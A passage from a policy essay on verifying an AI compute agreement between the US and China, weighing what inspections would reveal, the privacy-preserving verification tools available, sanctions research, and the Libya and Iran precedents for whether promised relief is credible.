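Daley's main worry is that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what monitors see. That leaves doubts about compliance, which politicians on the other side use to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI speeds this up because it can extract more information from the same records, including those collected years earlier. In early 1963, Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Other issues also divided them, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

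### What each check could give away

The more verification China accepted, the more it would reveal that could help American officials design the next export control. No such verification of AI exists yet, so the uses of the data described below are inferences from how the controls work now.

| Check | What it could reveal about China | How Washington could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | Smuggled chips and the companies holding them | Prosecute the sellers and restrict the countries they shipped through |
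| Location checks | Banned chips in particular buildings | Blacklist the operators |
| Data-centre visits | Server brands, memory, network equipment and spare parts | Restrict whichever imported part is scarcest |
| Workload checks | Military users, and projects that depend on foreign chips | Blacklist the users and cancel licences |
| Chip-factory inspection | Yields, foreign machines and suppliers | Stop repairs, materials or replacement machines |

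An honest inventory would include the smuggled chips, which may number in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia can use a chip's serial number to trace it to its first buyer, and investigators can then follow it through the middlemen. Companies holding smuggled chips would also have to confess to their own government, which restricts purchases of American chips, though Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that it often overlooks the black market. If Beijing left these chips out, it would begin the agreement with a false declaration that a single inspection could expose.

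Workload checks would be most damaging where the same company serves civilian and military customers. The United States justifies its controls partly by the risk that Chinese companies will pass chips to the armed forces. *The New York Times* found that several of the companies the United States had cleared to buy or assemble H200s had ties to blacklisted firms or worked as military contractors, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). One of them, New Matrix, listed an address that reporters found to be an empty shell. The reporters could establish who owned these companies but not what their chips were being used for. A monitor who found a military job running on those chips would give the United States the evidence to cut the company off.

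Inspectors who verify a chip factory's output can also work out a secret, its yield, which is the share of processors that work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 AI processors, and declares 240,000 working ones. An inspector who confirms those figures can calculate that the yield is 40 per cent. Inspectors could avoid learning this by counting only finished chips at the gate, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched the exits of missile plants. But China could then remove wafers earlier and finish the chips somewhere else.

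American officials could use the yield to judge how well the equipment controls were working. A list of machines awaiting repair would be even more useful. If the MATCH Act made such repairs depend on American permission, officials could use the list to decide which repairs to refuse.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A has to abandon the deal to exploit what it has learned. An American administration might not have to, because unless the agreement also covered export controls, it could add a Chinese supplier to the Entity List while respecting every limit on AI development. The agreement could forbid using inspection data this way, but China would struggle to prove a breach, because Washington could say it had learned of the supplier from its own intelligence.

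Denial creates much of what China would lose by disclosure. If China could buy chips freely, it would have no smuggled ones to declare, and a factory's yield would be an ordinary trade secret. An amnesty for chips already in China would therefore lower I, especially if Washington also promised not to pursue the sellers. But it would not protect the factories while Washington was still trying to slow them down.

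### What Washington may already know

China would lose less by admitting inspectors if they would mostly confirm what American intelligence has already found. Foreign toolmakers know which machines they sold to Chinese factories, and their engineers have serviced many of them. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit funded mostly by the US government, used open records to trace some smuggling through research institutions, Southeast Asian traders and shell companies.

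Outsiders can detect banned chips remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that in October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in China Telecom's network. Lava found them through Nvidia software that data centres use to monitor their servers, and which operators sometimes leave open to the internet. It couldn't tell where in the network the chips were. The discovery suggests that China can keep less secret than it might like, but it also shows that a routine maintenance record can become evidence of a violation.

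Public estimates are so uncertain that an inspector could add a great deal. The high estimate of smuggled chips that Feith cites is more than five times the low one, and the high estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is more than twice the low one. Classified estimates may be better, but Beijing doesn't know how much better. Even an inspection that only confirmed those estimates would be useful to Washington, because American officials could show the finding to a court or to a reluctant Dutch or Japanese government without revealing an intelligence source.

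Baker and colleagues consider declarations of chip ownership less sensitive than declarations of chip use, because only declarations of use contain model weights and algorithms that a rival could steal. They acknowledge that an adversary might use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite a similar risk. Their ranking makes sense for two countries that trade chips freely, but a country with a large smuggled stock may find its inventory more dangerous to disclose.

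China might also want to show its strength. If inspectors confirmed that Huawei's factories were producing good chips in large numbers, Washington might conclude that denial had failed and abandon it to avoid further diplomatic harm. But Coe and Vaynman assume in a footnote that a state will reveal any information that helps it, with or without an agreement, so inspections mainly add what it preferred to hide. Huawei already announces its chips years in advance. An inspector's findings would be more credible than Huawei's announcements, but China would have to let the inspector in before either side knew whether the findings would be flattering.

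Americans who favour the controls could read high yields as proof that too much equipment was reaching China, and low yields as proof that the controls were working. Disclosure would reduce the pressure for denial only if officials were open to concluding that denial is futile. Jensen Huang argues something close to this, but Congress is moving towards tighter controls.

### The summons of Nvidia

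Beijing has already objected publicly to chips that could transmit information about their owners. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip. Its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. The lawmakers' demand was real, and *China summons Nvidia over potential security concerns in H20 chips* (Thubron) connects it to the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress had introduced that May.

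Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). A few days later, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that its chips should never have such features. The Chinese regulator has published no technical evidence that the H20 had backdoors.

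Beijing then rejected the H20 and, in January 2026, restricted the H200 to special cases such as university research, as BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports. Protecting Huawei explains much of this record, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext.

Beijing's complaint has become harder to dismiss as fantasy, however. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has since confirmed it is developing a tool to locate its chips, but had not released it by October 2026. The Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, will require exporters to provide much of the tracking that Beijing complained about. A chip can prove its location without having a remote shutdown function, but a government that depends on foreign chips can't easily confirm that the shutdown function is absent. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification device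 that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

The dispute is good evidence that China would resist a location check designed and controlled by Americans, but weaker evidence that it would resist a device that Chinese engineers had helped design and that American data centres also had to install.

### What encryption and joint design can hide

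Engineers hope to reduce the harm from disclosure by building monitors that reveal very little. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a monitoring tool eases the trade-off if the inspected state can limit what the tool collects and confirm that the limit holds. Nuclear researchers have worked on two such methods. An information barrier measures a warhead but removes the sensitive details from the result. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that two objects match without revealing what either looks like.

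Baker and colleagues describe similar tools for AI. With Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips, each side encrypts its data so that only a program that both sides have examined can read it. China could supply a model and its training records, and the United States could supply a test. The program would run the test and return a signed answer, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". The jointly trusted facility for rerunning jobs could likewise release only a few bits of data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted some of this technology with Anthropic.

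Such tools would help most with workload checks, because inspectors could confirm that a training run followed the rules without seeing the model's weights, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Jointly built devices would address China's fear of American backdoors, but each side would still have to check that the finished hardware matched the design.

Daley wants any verification system to pass a test he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to see what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, and to confirm that the evidence of compliance did not expose other secrets. He reports that researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could resist a hostile state. Answers that are harmless individually may still reveal sensitive information when combined. For example, if monitors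 learn each month how many chips were available, they can work out how often China's data centres break down.

A verification device cannot hide a fact that it has to prove. Vaynman gives the example of an agreement that requires a state to reveal where its military bases are. In a chip agreement, the total number of chips may be that kind of secret. The United States would learn from a declared count how much compute China has, and could compare the count with import records to estimate how much of it China made or smuggled.

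Cryptography could reduce this leak. China could keep an encrypted register of its chips and reveal only that the total was below a limit. Inspectors who found a chip could check whether it was registered without seeing the other entries. This would hide the smuggling routes much better than an open list. But the proof would cover only registered chips, and a state that wanted to cheat would leave the extra ones out.

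Inspectors would still have to look for chips outside the register. If they had a 95 per cent chance of catching a forbidden job in a declared data centre but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, China would run the job in the hidden one. Finding it could require factory records, interviews with staff and intelligence work, none of which can be reduced to a "pass" or "fail" from a sealed machine. A neutral body could collect the information and report only its conclusion, but UNSCOM was also supposed to be neutral, and the United States used it to spy on Iraq.

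China's computing gets harder to verify as China makes more of its own chips. Suppose outsiders know how many chips China has imported and can estimate its domestic output to within 25 per cent. If domestic chips supply a fifth of China's compute, the uncertainty is 5 per cent of the total, which a verifier might tolerate. If they supply four fifths, the uncertainty is 20 per cent, and the verifier would have much more reason to demand access to the factories that China most wants to protect.

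## When sanctioned states give way

Since the First World War, governments have often withheld trade, money or technology from other states to make them change a policy. Political scientists have compiled large datasets of these cases but disagree widely about how often the pressure worked. They agree much more about which kinds of states resist it, and China has most of the features of those states.

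### How often sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott built the best-known dataset of sanctions cases. They gave each case one score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, so a somewhat favourable result to which sanctions made a modest contribution would qualify. In their 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases were successes. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the study to 174 cases, and the success rate was still about a third.

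Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions were threatened or imposed before it did so, and nothing else explained the change better. In 18 cases he concluded that force had decided the outcome, as when guerrilla war ended white rule in Rhodesia. In eight others the target had conceded nothing of substance, six were commercial disputes, and he could not decide on three. Three of the five successes he accepted concerned trivial issues, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners.

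The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hufbauer and his co-authors asked whether sanctions had helped, while Pape asked whether they could replace military force. Hufbauer's looser test is closer to the question about China, because denying it chips could make Beijing more willing to admit inspectors even if a frightening AI accident were the main reason it agreed.

Pape distinguishes sanctions from strategic embargoes, which withhold critical goods to slow a rival's military progress, and he excludes embargoes because they are "not contingent, and therefore not coercive". American chip controls have mostly been embargoes in this sense, since Washington has never told Beijing what inspections would end them. The low success rate of sanctions is therefore a guide to how withholding chips until China accepts verification might work if Washington tried it, not evidence that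 such an offer has already failed.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents a much larger dataset of 1,412 cases. In 567 of them, a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them, and almost half of all the cases are trade disputes. The success rate depends heavily on whether a negotiated settlement, in which both sides give something, counts as a success.

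| Count | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, 1914–1990 | 40 | 115 | About a third |
| Pape's recount, valid cases only | 5 | 85 | 6% |
| Morgan and colleagues, target gives way fully or partly | 384 | 1,412 | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues, negotiated settlements included | 576 | 1,412 | 41% |

The last two rates treat cases with no known outcome as failures. Without those cases, they rise to 37.5 and 56 per cent. The count that includes settlements is probably more relevant to verification, since any reciprocal agreement with China would be a negotiated settlement.

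### Why threats can work better than sanctions

A government that knows it would give way under sanctions has good reason to give way before they start and avoid the damage. Sanctions are therefore imposed mostly on governments that have already decided complying would be worse than the sanctions, which researchers call a selection effect. Suppose a powerful state threatens 100 others, and 40 comply at once. It imposes sanctions on the remaining 60, and nine of those give way. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 15 per cent, although the pressure worked on 49 of the 100 states.

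Real cases show a milder version of this. If settlements count as successes, threats alone succeeded in 262 of the cases in Morgan and colleagues' data, about 46 per cent of those that never went beyond a threat. Imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 of 845 cases, or about 37 per cent. The gap would probably be wider if governments never bluffed, since a threat that the sender drops counts as a failure.

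The selection argument doesn't fit chip denial well. The United States imposed controls in October 2022 without first threatening them or making a demand that China could meet. A state still under sanctions is usually assumed to have weighed the demand and refused it, but that assumption doesn't hold for China and verification. China may be more willing to agree than a typical sanctioned state, because nobody has yet offered to ease the controls in exchange for verification.

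But China has spent four years adapting to the controls, as sanctioned states do after refusing to give in. It has expanded its chip factories, and its companies have found smugglers and rented computing abroad. A threat in 2021 could have let China avoid all of this expense by agreeing, while relief now would spare it only the part it has not yet spent.

### Why rivals concede less than allies

Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) attributes the difference between allies and adversaries to how many future disputes each expects. A state that expects more disputes with the government pressuring it must consider how conceding now would affect the next one. Conceding may strengthen its rival materially, and it also shows that pressure works. An ally that expects few such disputes can consider the demand in isolation.

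In a hypothetical example, sanctions do a state 7 units of harm, while the concession that would end them does 5, plus another 4 if another serious dispute follows. An ally of the sanctioning state that puts the chance of such a dispute at 10 per cent expects to lose 5.4 units by conceding, so it gives way. An adversary that puts the chance at 90 per cent expects to lose 8.6, so it refuses and endures the sanctions.

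Drezner argues that the same expectations make governments more willing to sanction adversaries, because they benefit whenever a rival suffers more than they do. They are more reluctant to hurt an ally. They therefore use sanctions most readily against the states that concede least, which is the paradox in his title.

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two states had been on cordial terms, 33 per cent where relations had been neutral and 19 per cent where they had been antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes in the antagonistic group involved military force or the threat of it, and four of those seven came from the Second World War. These cases offer very little evidence that economic pressure alone can make an adversary give way.

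The pattern is not statistically robust, however. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the earlier edition's data and found that most of the relationships that edition relied on were not statistically significant. The 2007 edition describes its own regressions as modest support for the importance of prior relations. Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, warns that the cases vary too much for easy generalisation and that the models omit a great deal.

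Drezner's argument predicts that China will make small concessions, and fewer of them as the rivalry deepens. In the decision rule, expecting future conflict raises the disclosure cost (I) and the political cost of yielding (T). Drezner's argument also predicts that Washington will tolerate a long deadlock as long as the controls hurt China more than they hurt American companies.

Drezner's reasoning suggests that China would resist one-sided checks most, though he was not writing about inspections. Such checks would give the United States information and a precedent for further demands, while China would learn nothing about American data centres. Reciprocal checks would give both governments information, and so would shift the balance between them less.

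### Nuclear programmes, and two states that depended on Washington

Nicholas Miller tested the selection argument on nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off American aid to countries that traded, without adequate safeguards, in the technology used to make bomb material. Before then, a government considering a bomb could reasonably hope that Washington would overlook it. Miller used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 to test whether states that depended on the United States economically and militarily were less likely to start a weapons programme, and whether this changed once the threat of sanctions was credible. He also compiled a record of American nonproliferation sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

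Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that after the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions deterred states that depended on Washington from starting nuclear weapons programmes, because they could foresee the penalty. Sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way, because the states that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little American trade or aid to lose. Miller reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

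Dependence on the United States often comes with American protection, which gives a state less need for its own bomb, so protection may explain some of the restraint attributed to sanctions. Miller's comparison over time partly answers this objection, because some protected states started programmes before the threat of sanctions became credible. But the main nuclear exporters were also tightening their rules in the 1970s, so American sanctions may not be the only cause of the later restraint. Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, found the evidence on sanctions convincing.

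South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when President Park Chung-hee feared that American troops would leave. It arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, pressed it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American officials warned that the plant would endanger nuclear financing and the wider alliance. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, which committed it to international inspection of its nuclear material, and gave up the French plant in early 1976. The threat was enough, so South Korea suffered no economic damage. Pape includes this among his five successes, though he finds the causes unclear.

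Taiwan gave way almost as quickly, but less honestly. In August 1976 the United States held up a shipment of nuclear fuel and licences for two reactors, and demanded that Taiwan stop reprocessing. Early the next year Taiwan dismantled a reprocessing facility and let American experts examine its nuclear sites. Pape counts the case as a failure for sanctions because he concludes that Taiwan went on reprocessing at a larger secret plant and by 1988 had enough plutonium for at least ten weapons. The United States learned of the secret reprocessing from a spy. Taiwan then closed the plant and surrendered the plutonium, but Pape found no evidence of an economic threat in 1988. He suggests that Taiwan may have feared a Chinese invasion or the loss of American protection.

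Both governments accepted monitoring under pressure, so dependence can make a state willing to be monitored, as compute verification requires. Taiwan's case also shows that a state can admit inspectors to the sites they know about and continue the same work elsewhere. China could similarly open its declared data centres while hiding others.

South Korea and Taiwan were conceding to a country they relied on for defence, not to an enemy, and giving way helped to preserve that protection. Both had also started their nuclear programmes before Congress made the penalty predictable, so the pressure could still surprise them. China, by contrast, has expected American cut-offs for years and has built its chip industry partly to survive them. In that respect it is closer to the governments whose determined programmes Miller found sanctions could not stop, although verification would require China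 to reveal its chip industry, not dismantle it.

### Where China falls

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to expect less from sanctions against very large targets that are "strong, stable, hostile, and autocratic", a description that China fits in full. In their median case the sanctioning side's economy was nearly 105 times as large as the target's, whereas the American economy is less than twice as large as China's. They found that relative size made little difference across most of their cases, but few of those cases are useful evidence about two economies so close in size. They also found that sanctions succeeded against 28 per cent of autocracies, compared with 47 per cent of democracies.

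Chip denial also costs China little as a share of national output, the usual measure. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of output, and failed ones 1.6 per cent. The H200s that Chinese companies ordered were worth over $50 billion, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of China's annual output. AI may be worth more than this measure suggests to leaders who expect it to decide future power, but that expectation also gives them more reason to avoid depending on an American supplier.

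China's dependence on foreign technology is narrow, but it cannot yet replace the best AI chips and chipmaking machines. A student prize essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), applies the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic leverage: the target must need the relationship more than the country applying pressure does, it must be unable to buy the good elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough to grant. The essay concludes that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of them. That seems too sweeping for those chips and machines. The essay is more persuasive about the size of the demand, because Beijing will not give up technological self-reliance to obtain chips. Requesting chip declarations would be a much smaller demand, though requesting inspections of chip factories might not be.

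The success rates of Hufbauer and colleagues show how much depends on the size of the demand and on how one classifies the relationship.

| Demand on the target | Success when prior relations were neutral | Success when prior relations were antagonistic |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 68% | 13% |
| Other major policy change | 29% | 0% |

Their earlier edition classed nuclear nonproliferation as a modest goal, so a researcher might put chip declarations in the top row and factory inspections in the bottom one. US-China relations are just as hard to classify, since the two countries trade heavily and their governments hold summits while preparing for war with each other. Depending on these two judgements, the historical success rate that applies to a demand on China could be anything from 0 to 68 per cent. Each figure is also based on a small number of cases, which makes it even less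 reliable.

Chip denial also becomes less likely to work as it goes on. Sanctions that succeeded lasted 4.4 years on average, and those that failed lasted 8.4. In the dataset of Morgan and colleagues, three quarters of cases with a known end were over within 2.7 years, and chip denial has now lasted more than four. Cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan may help, because 51 per cent of multilateral cases in the same dataset succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of unilateral ones. Hufbauer and colleagues found no such advantage on average, but did find one when the goal was ambitious.

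All of these comparisons stretch the evidence. China was the target in only about 45 of the 1,412 cases, and few cases in any of the studies involve pressure on a great power over its security. The large datasets record whether a state met a demand, and Miller studied whether it started or stopped a weapons programme, but neither measures how much inspection a state would accept. Iran and Libya show that a hostile state can admit inspectors while under sanctions, and China has made concessions when threatened with exclusion from something it valued.

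If threats do work better than sanctions, Washington's most useful leverage may come from restrictions it has not yet imposed. If the MATCH Act passes, for example, American officials could threaten to stop servicing of restricted machines in Chinese factories unless Beijing accepted specified checks by a deadline. That threat would resemble the pressure on South Korea more closely than the existing chip bans do. But it would also give Chinese factories a reason to stockpile spare parts and train their own engineers in the meantime.

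## Whether China would believe a promise of relief

Pressure gives a state a reason to comply only if the state expects compliance to end the pressure. In the decision rule, this is p, the chance that relief arrives and lasts. Washington has never promised China relief in return for compliance, so there is no direct evidence of how Beijing would judge such a promise. The best available evidence is what happened to Libya and Iran, which both made such bargains, and how the United States has conducted its chip policy since 2022.

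### The assurance dilemma

In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that a government making a threat has to convince its target that refusing will bring harm and that complying will not. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* phrases the second part as a promise: "if you comply, I will not harm you". Steps that make the threat more credible tend to make this promise less credible, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. If Congress writes sanctions into law, for example, the target has less hope of outlasting them, but also less reason to think a president could lift them.

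Suppose a target expects the pressure to continue with probability t if it refuses and with probability a if it complies. Complying then improves its chance of relief by t − a. The p in the decision rule must be this difference, because the rule compares accepting with refusing. In the earlier example, China accepted when p was 0.6 and refused when it was 0.3. Under moderate controls, t might be 0.8 and a might be 0.2, so p would be 0.6. If harsher controls raised t to 0.95 and a to 0.65, p would fall to 0.3 and China would refuse, even though the threat had become more credible.

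Pauly studies attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. According to a Brown University summary of his book, strong states often fail to get their way because the target expects punishment whatever it does. The four cases can show how this fear arises, but all four countries were far weaker than China. A target may also refuse because it values its weapons more than the relief.

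Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, explain why this problem is worse for powerful states. Power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so. Little prevents a powerful state from making another demand later, so it needs a reputation for restraint. Cebul and colleagues tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who responded to a hypothetical coercive dispute with China, and the results supported it.

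The survey respondents were not Chinese officials, and they risked nothing by their answers. But if Americans doubt China's assurances when it is powerful and lacks a record of restraint, officials in Beijing probably have similar doubts about the United States. American control over the chip supply chain is a form of power, so it should increase those doubts.

### Libya

In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya handed over two suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. Libya later agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 victims. It would pay 40 per cent when the UN sanctions formally ended, 40 per cent when the United States lifted its own, and the rest when the United States took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

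Libyan officials approached Britain about their weapons programmes in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December, Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and it let in American, British and international inspectors. Within weeks, the most sensitive nuclear equipment was on its way to Tennessee. The United States allowed most trade to resume in April 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

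Officials in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its weapons programs. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue that force and sanctions had achieved little while Washington seemed to want Muammar Gaddafi gone. They think later pressure worked because the United States and Britain asked him to change his policies rather than give up power, and matched each Libyan concession with one of their own. Economic trouble at home also made him more willing to settle.

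The bargain then held for about seven years. In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and from March the United States and its allies bombed his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 agreement had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. When an American official proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its government threatened to cancel a planned summit with President Trump.

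These governments had their own reasons for keeping nuclear programmes, and Libya's programme was too primitive to have deterred anyone in 2011. Much of its centrifuge equipment was still in boxes when Libya gave it up. China already has nuclear weapons, so it has little reason to expect Gaddafi's fate.

But Western governments had kept their promises on trade and diplomacy and still helped to overthrow him in a separate dispute. Washington could easily honour an agreement to relax its chip rules and then cut off some of the same buyers over human rights, Russia or Taiwan. In October 2019, it blacklisted the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and Megvii over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. An assurance that covered only the chip rules would not protect China from being cut off for other reasons.

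### Iran

Iran's experience is closer to what China would be considering, because Iran kept a large nuclear industry and let inspectors monitor it. China was also one of the six powers that negotiated the July 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor its enrichment plants continuously, along with its uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. A dispute over access to any other site had to end within 24 days. In January 2016, after the agency had confirmed the first steps, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their main nuclear sanctions.

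Sanctions had done much to bring this about. They roughly halved Iran's oil exports after 2011, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 promising to end the country's isolation. But Iran also went from a few hundred centrifuges to many thousands while the sanctions were tightening. Negotiations moved forward once the Obama administration signalled that Iran could keep some enrichment, so complying no longer meant giving up the whole programme. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) treats the bargaining with Iran as evidence that assurances can work.

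Iran never received some of the promised relief, because the United States kept other sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights, and many European banks stayed away for fear of breaking them. On 8 May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the agreement, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. The sanctions that returned later that year cut Iran's oil exports further than the earlier ones had. The United States also punished Chinese companies that kept dealing with Iran, including two units of the shipping company COSCO in 2019.

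Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the extra inspections it had accepted in 2015. It kept some cameras running but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave it, which Biden could not give, and the two sides never reached a deal.

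Sanctions put Iran under severe economic pressure both before 2015 and after 2018, but inspectors gained access after the first round and lost it after the second. The broken assurance of sanctions relief is probably part of the reason, though unlikely to be all of it, because the second round came with much larger demands and Iran could hope that Trump would lose the 2020 election.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors in July. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in late September over Chinese and Russian objections. At the end of 2025 inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but had no access to the bombed enrichment plants. They could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to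 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran protected Iran much less than it protected the Western signatories. Any Western signatory could bring back the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, and no veto could stop it. Iran could respond to American cheating only by reducing its own compliance, which gave other governments a reason to punish it. Iran also could not take back what inspectors had learned about its industry.

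### What Beijing would have to believe about chips

American officials have usually justified chip denial as a way to stay ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other technologies (quoted in Phillips-Robins and Tan, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, 2026). Denial for this purpose is open-ended, because the reason for it would remain even if an inspector confirmed that China had declared every chip and was breaking no rule.

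Conditional denial would name the acts that would end it. A government can tell whether the denial it faces is conditional by asking whether anything it could do, short of giving up the competition, would oblige the other side to stop. Today, admitting inspectors to China would not oblige Washington to lift its controls. But Washington could set conditions for lifting controls that serve one of its stated aims, keeping American chips away from the Chinese armed forces, because inspectors at a commercial data centre could help establish whether that aim had been met. It could therefore offer relief from the controls it justifies as preventing military use and keep those it justifies as protecting its lead, although in practice the same rules serve both purposes.

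The H20 and H200 reversals have made both halves of the promise harder to believe. Washington cut off the H20 although China had broken no agreement, and later offered better chips without asking for inspections. If Beijing thinks American policy depends on American politics and not on what China does, then t and a are equal and p is zero. Beijing could then believe it had a good chance of getting chips and still see no reason to admit inspectors in exchange for them.

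Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune in August 2025 that "political whim and personalist politics" now decided which chips the United States would sell. A milder commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on the May 2026 summit attributes the mixed American messages about chips to a conflict between keeping a technological lead and keeping foreign markets. On that reading, Beijing would have allies in the United States, because Nvidia and its supporters would lobby to keep any relief in place. But they would also lobby for relief without inspections.

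The terms of the H200 sales are another reason to doubt that relief would last. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* notes that some commentators regard the 25 per cent charge as an illegal fee for a licence. A court could therefore overturn the arrangement even if both governments wanted to keep it.

### What Congress could add

President Obama made the agreement with Iran without a vote of approval from Congress, and majorities in both houses opposed it. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". The sanctions laws remained in place, and Obama suspended the sanctions with waivers that he and his successor had to keep renewing. To leave the agreement, Trump only had to stop renewing the waivers and restore the sanctions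 that Obama had ended by executive order.

If Congress passes the chip bills in this year's defence act, a president who wanted to trade relief for inspections might need its consent, which could take years. A 1974 law, for example, denied normal trade status to communist countries that restricted emigration. President Clinton found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress did not lift the restriction until December 2012, in an act that also imposed new sanctions on Russian officials. If the AI Overwatch Act's ban has an end date, it would expire without a vote.

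A promise of relief might be more durable if Congress voted for it. Legislators who had supported relief would find it awkward to demand its withdrawal, and support from both parties would give Beijing reason to think the policy could survive an election. But Congress can obstruct relief more easily than it can protect it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president wide authority to restrict exports for national security. Even if Congress repealed a chip ban, a later president could impose a similar one through BIS without a vote. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the president's power over exports to China, which few members would support. A treaty would not be much safer, since presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 without asking the Senate.

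More modestly, Congress could write the conditions for relief into the ban. A 1996 law on Libya listed the UN resolutions that Libya had to satisfy, and President Bush ended the law's sanctions in April 2004 by certifying that Libya had satisfied them. A chip law could similarly require the Commerce Department to license stated quantities of chips once inspectors had confirmed stated facts. Beijing would at least know the conditions in advance, and would not need a second vote in Congress after it had met them.

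### Stated conditions and staged deliveries

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes turning chip export controls into a Secure Chips Agreement that would apply to every country. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found compliant with its safety rules. Belfield models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the nuclear exports that states without international safeguards can receive. The agreement could start with a small membership because a few American allies control the supply chain.

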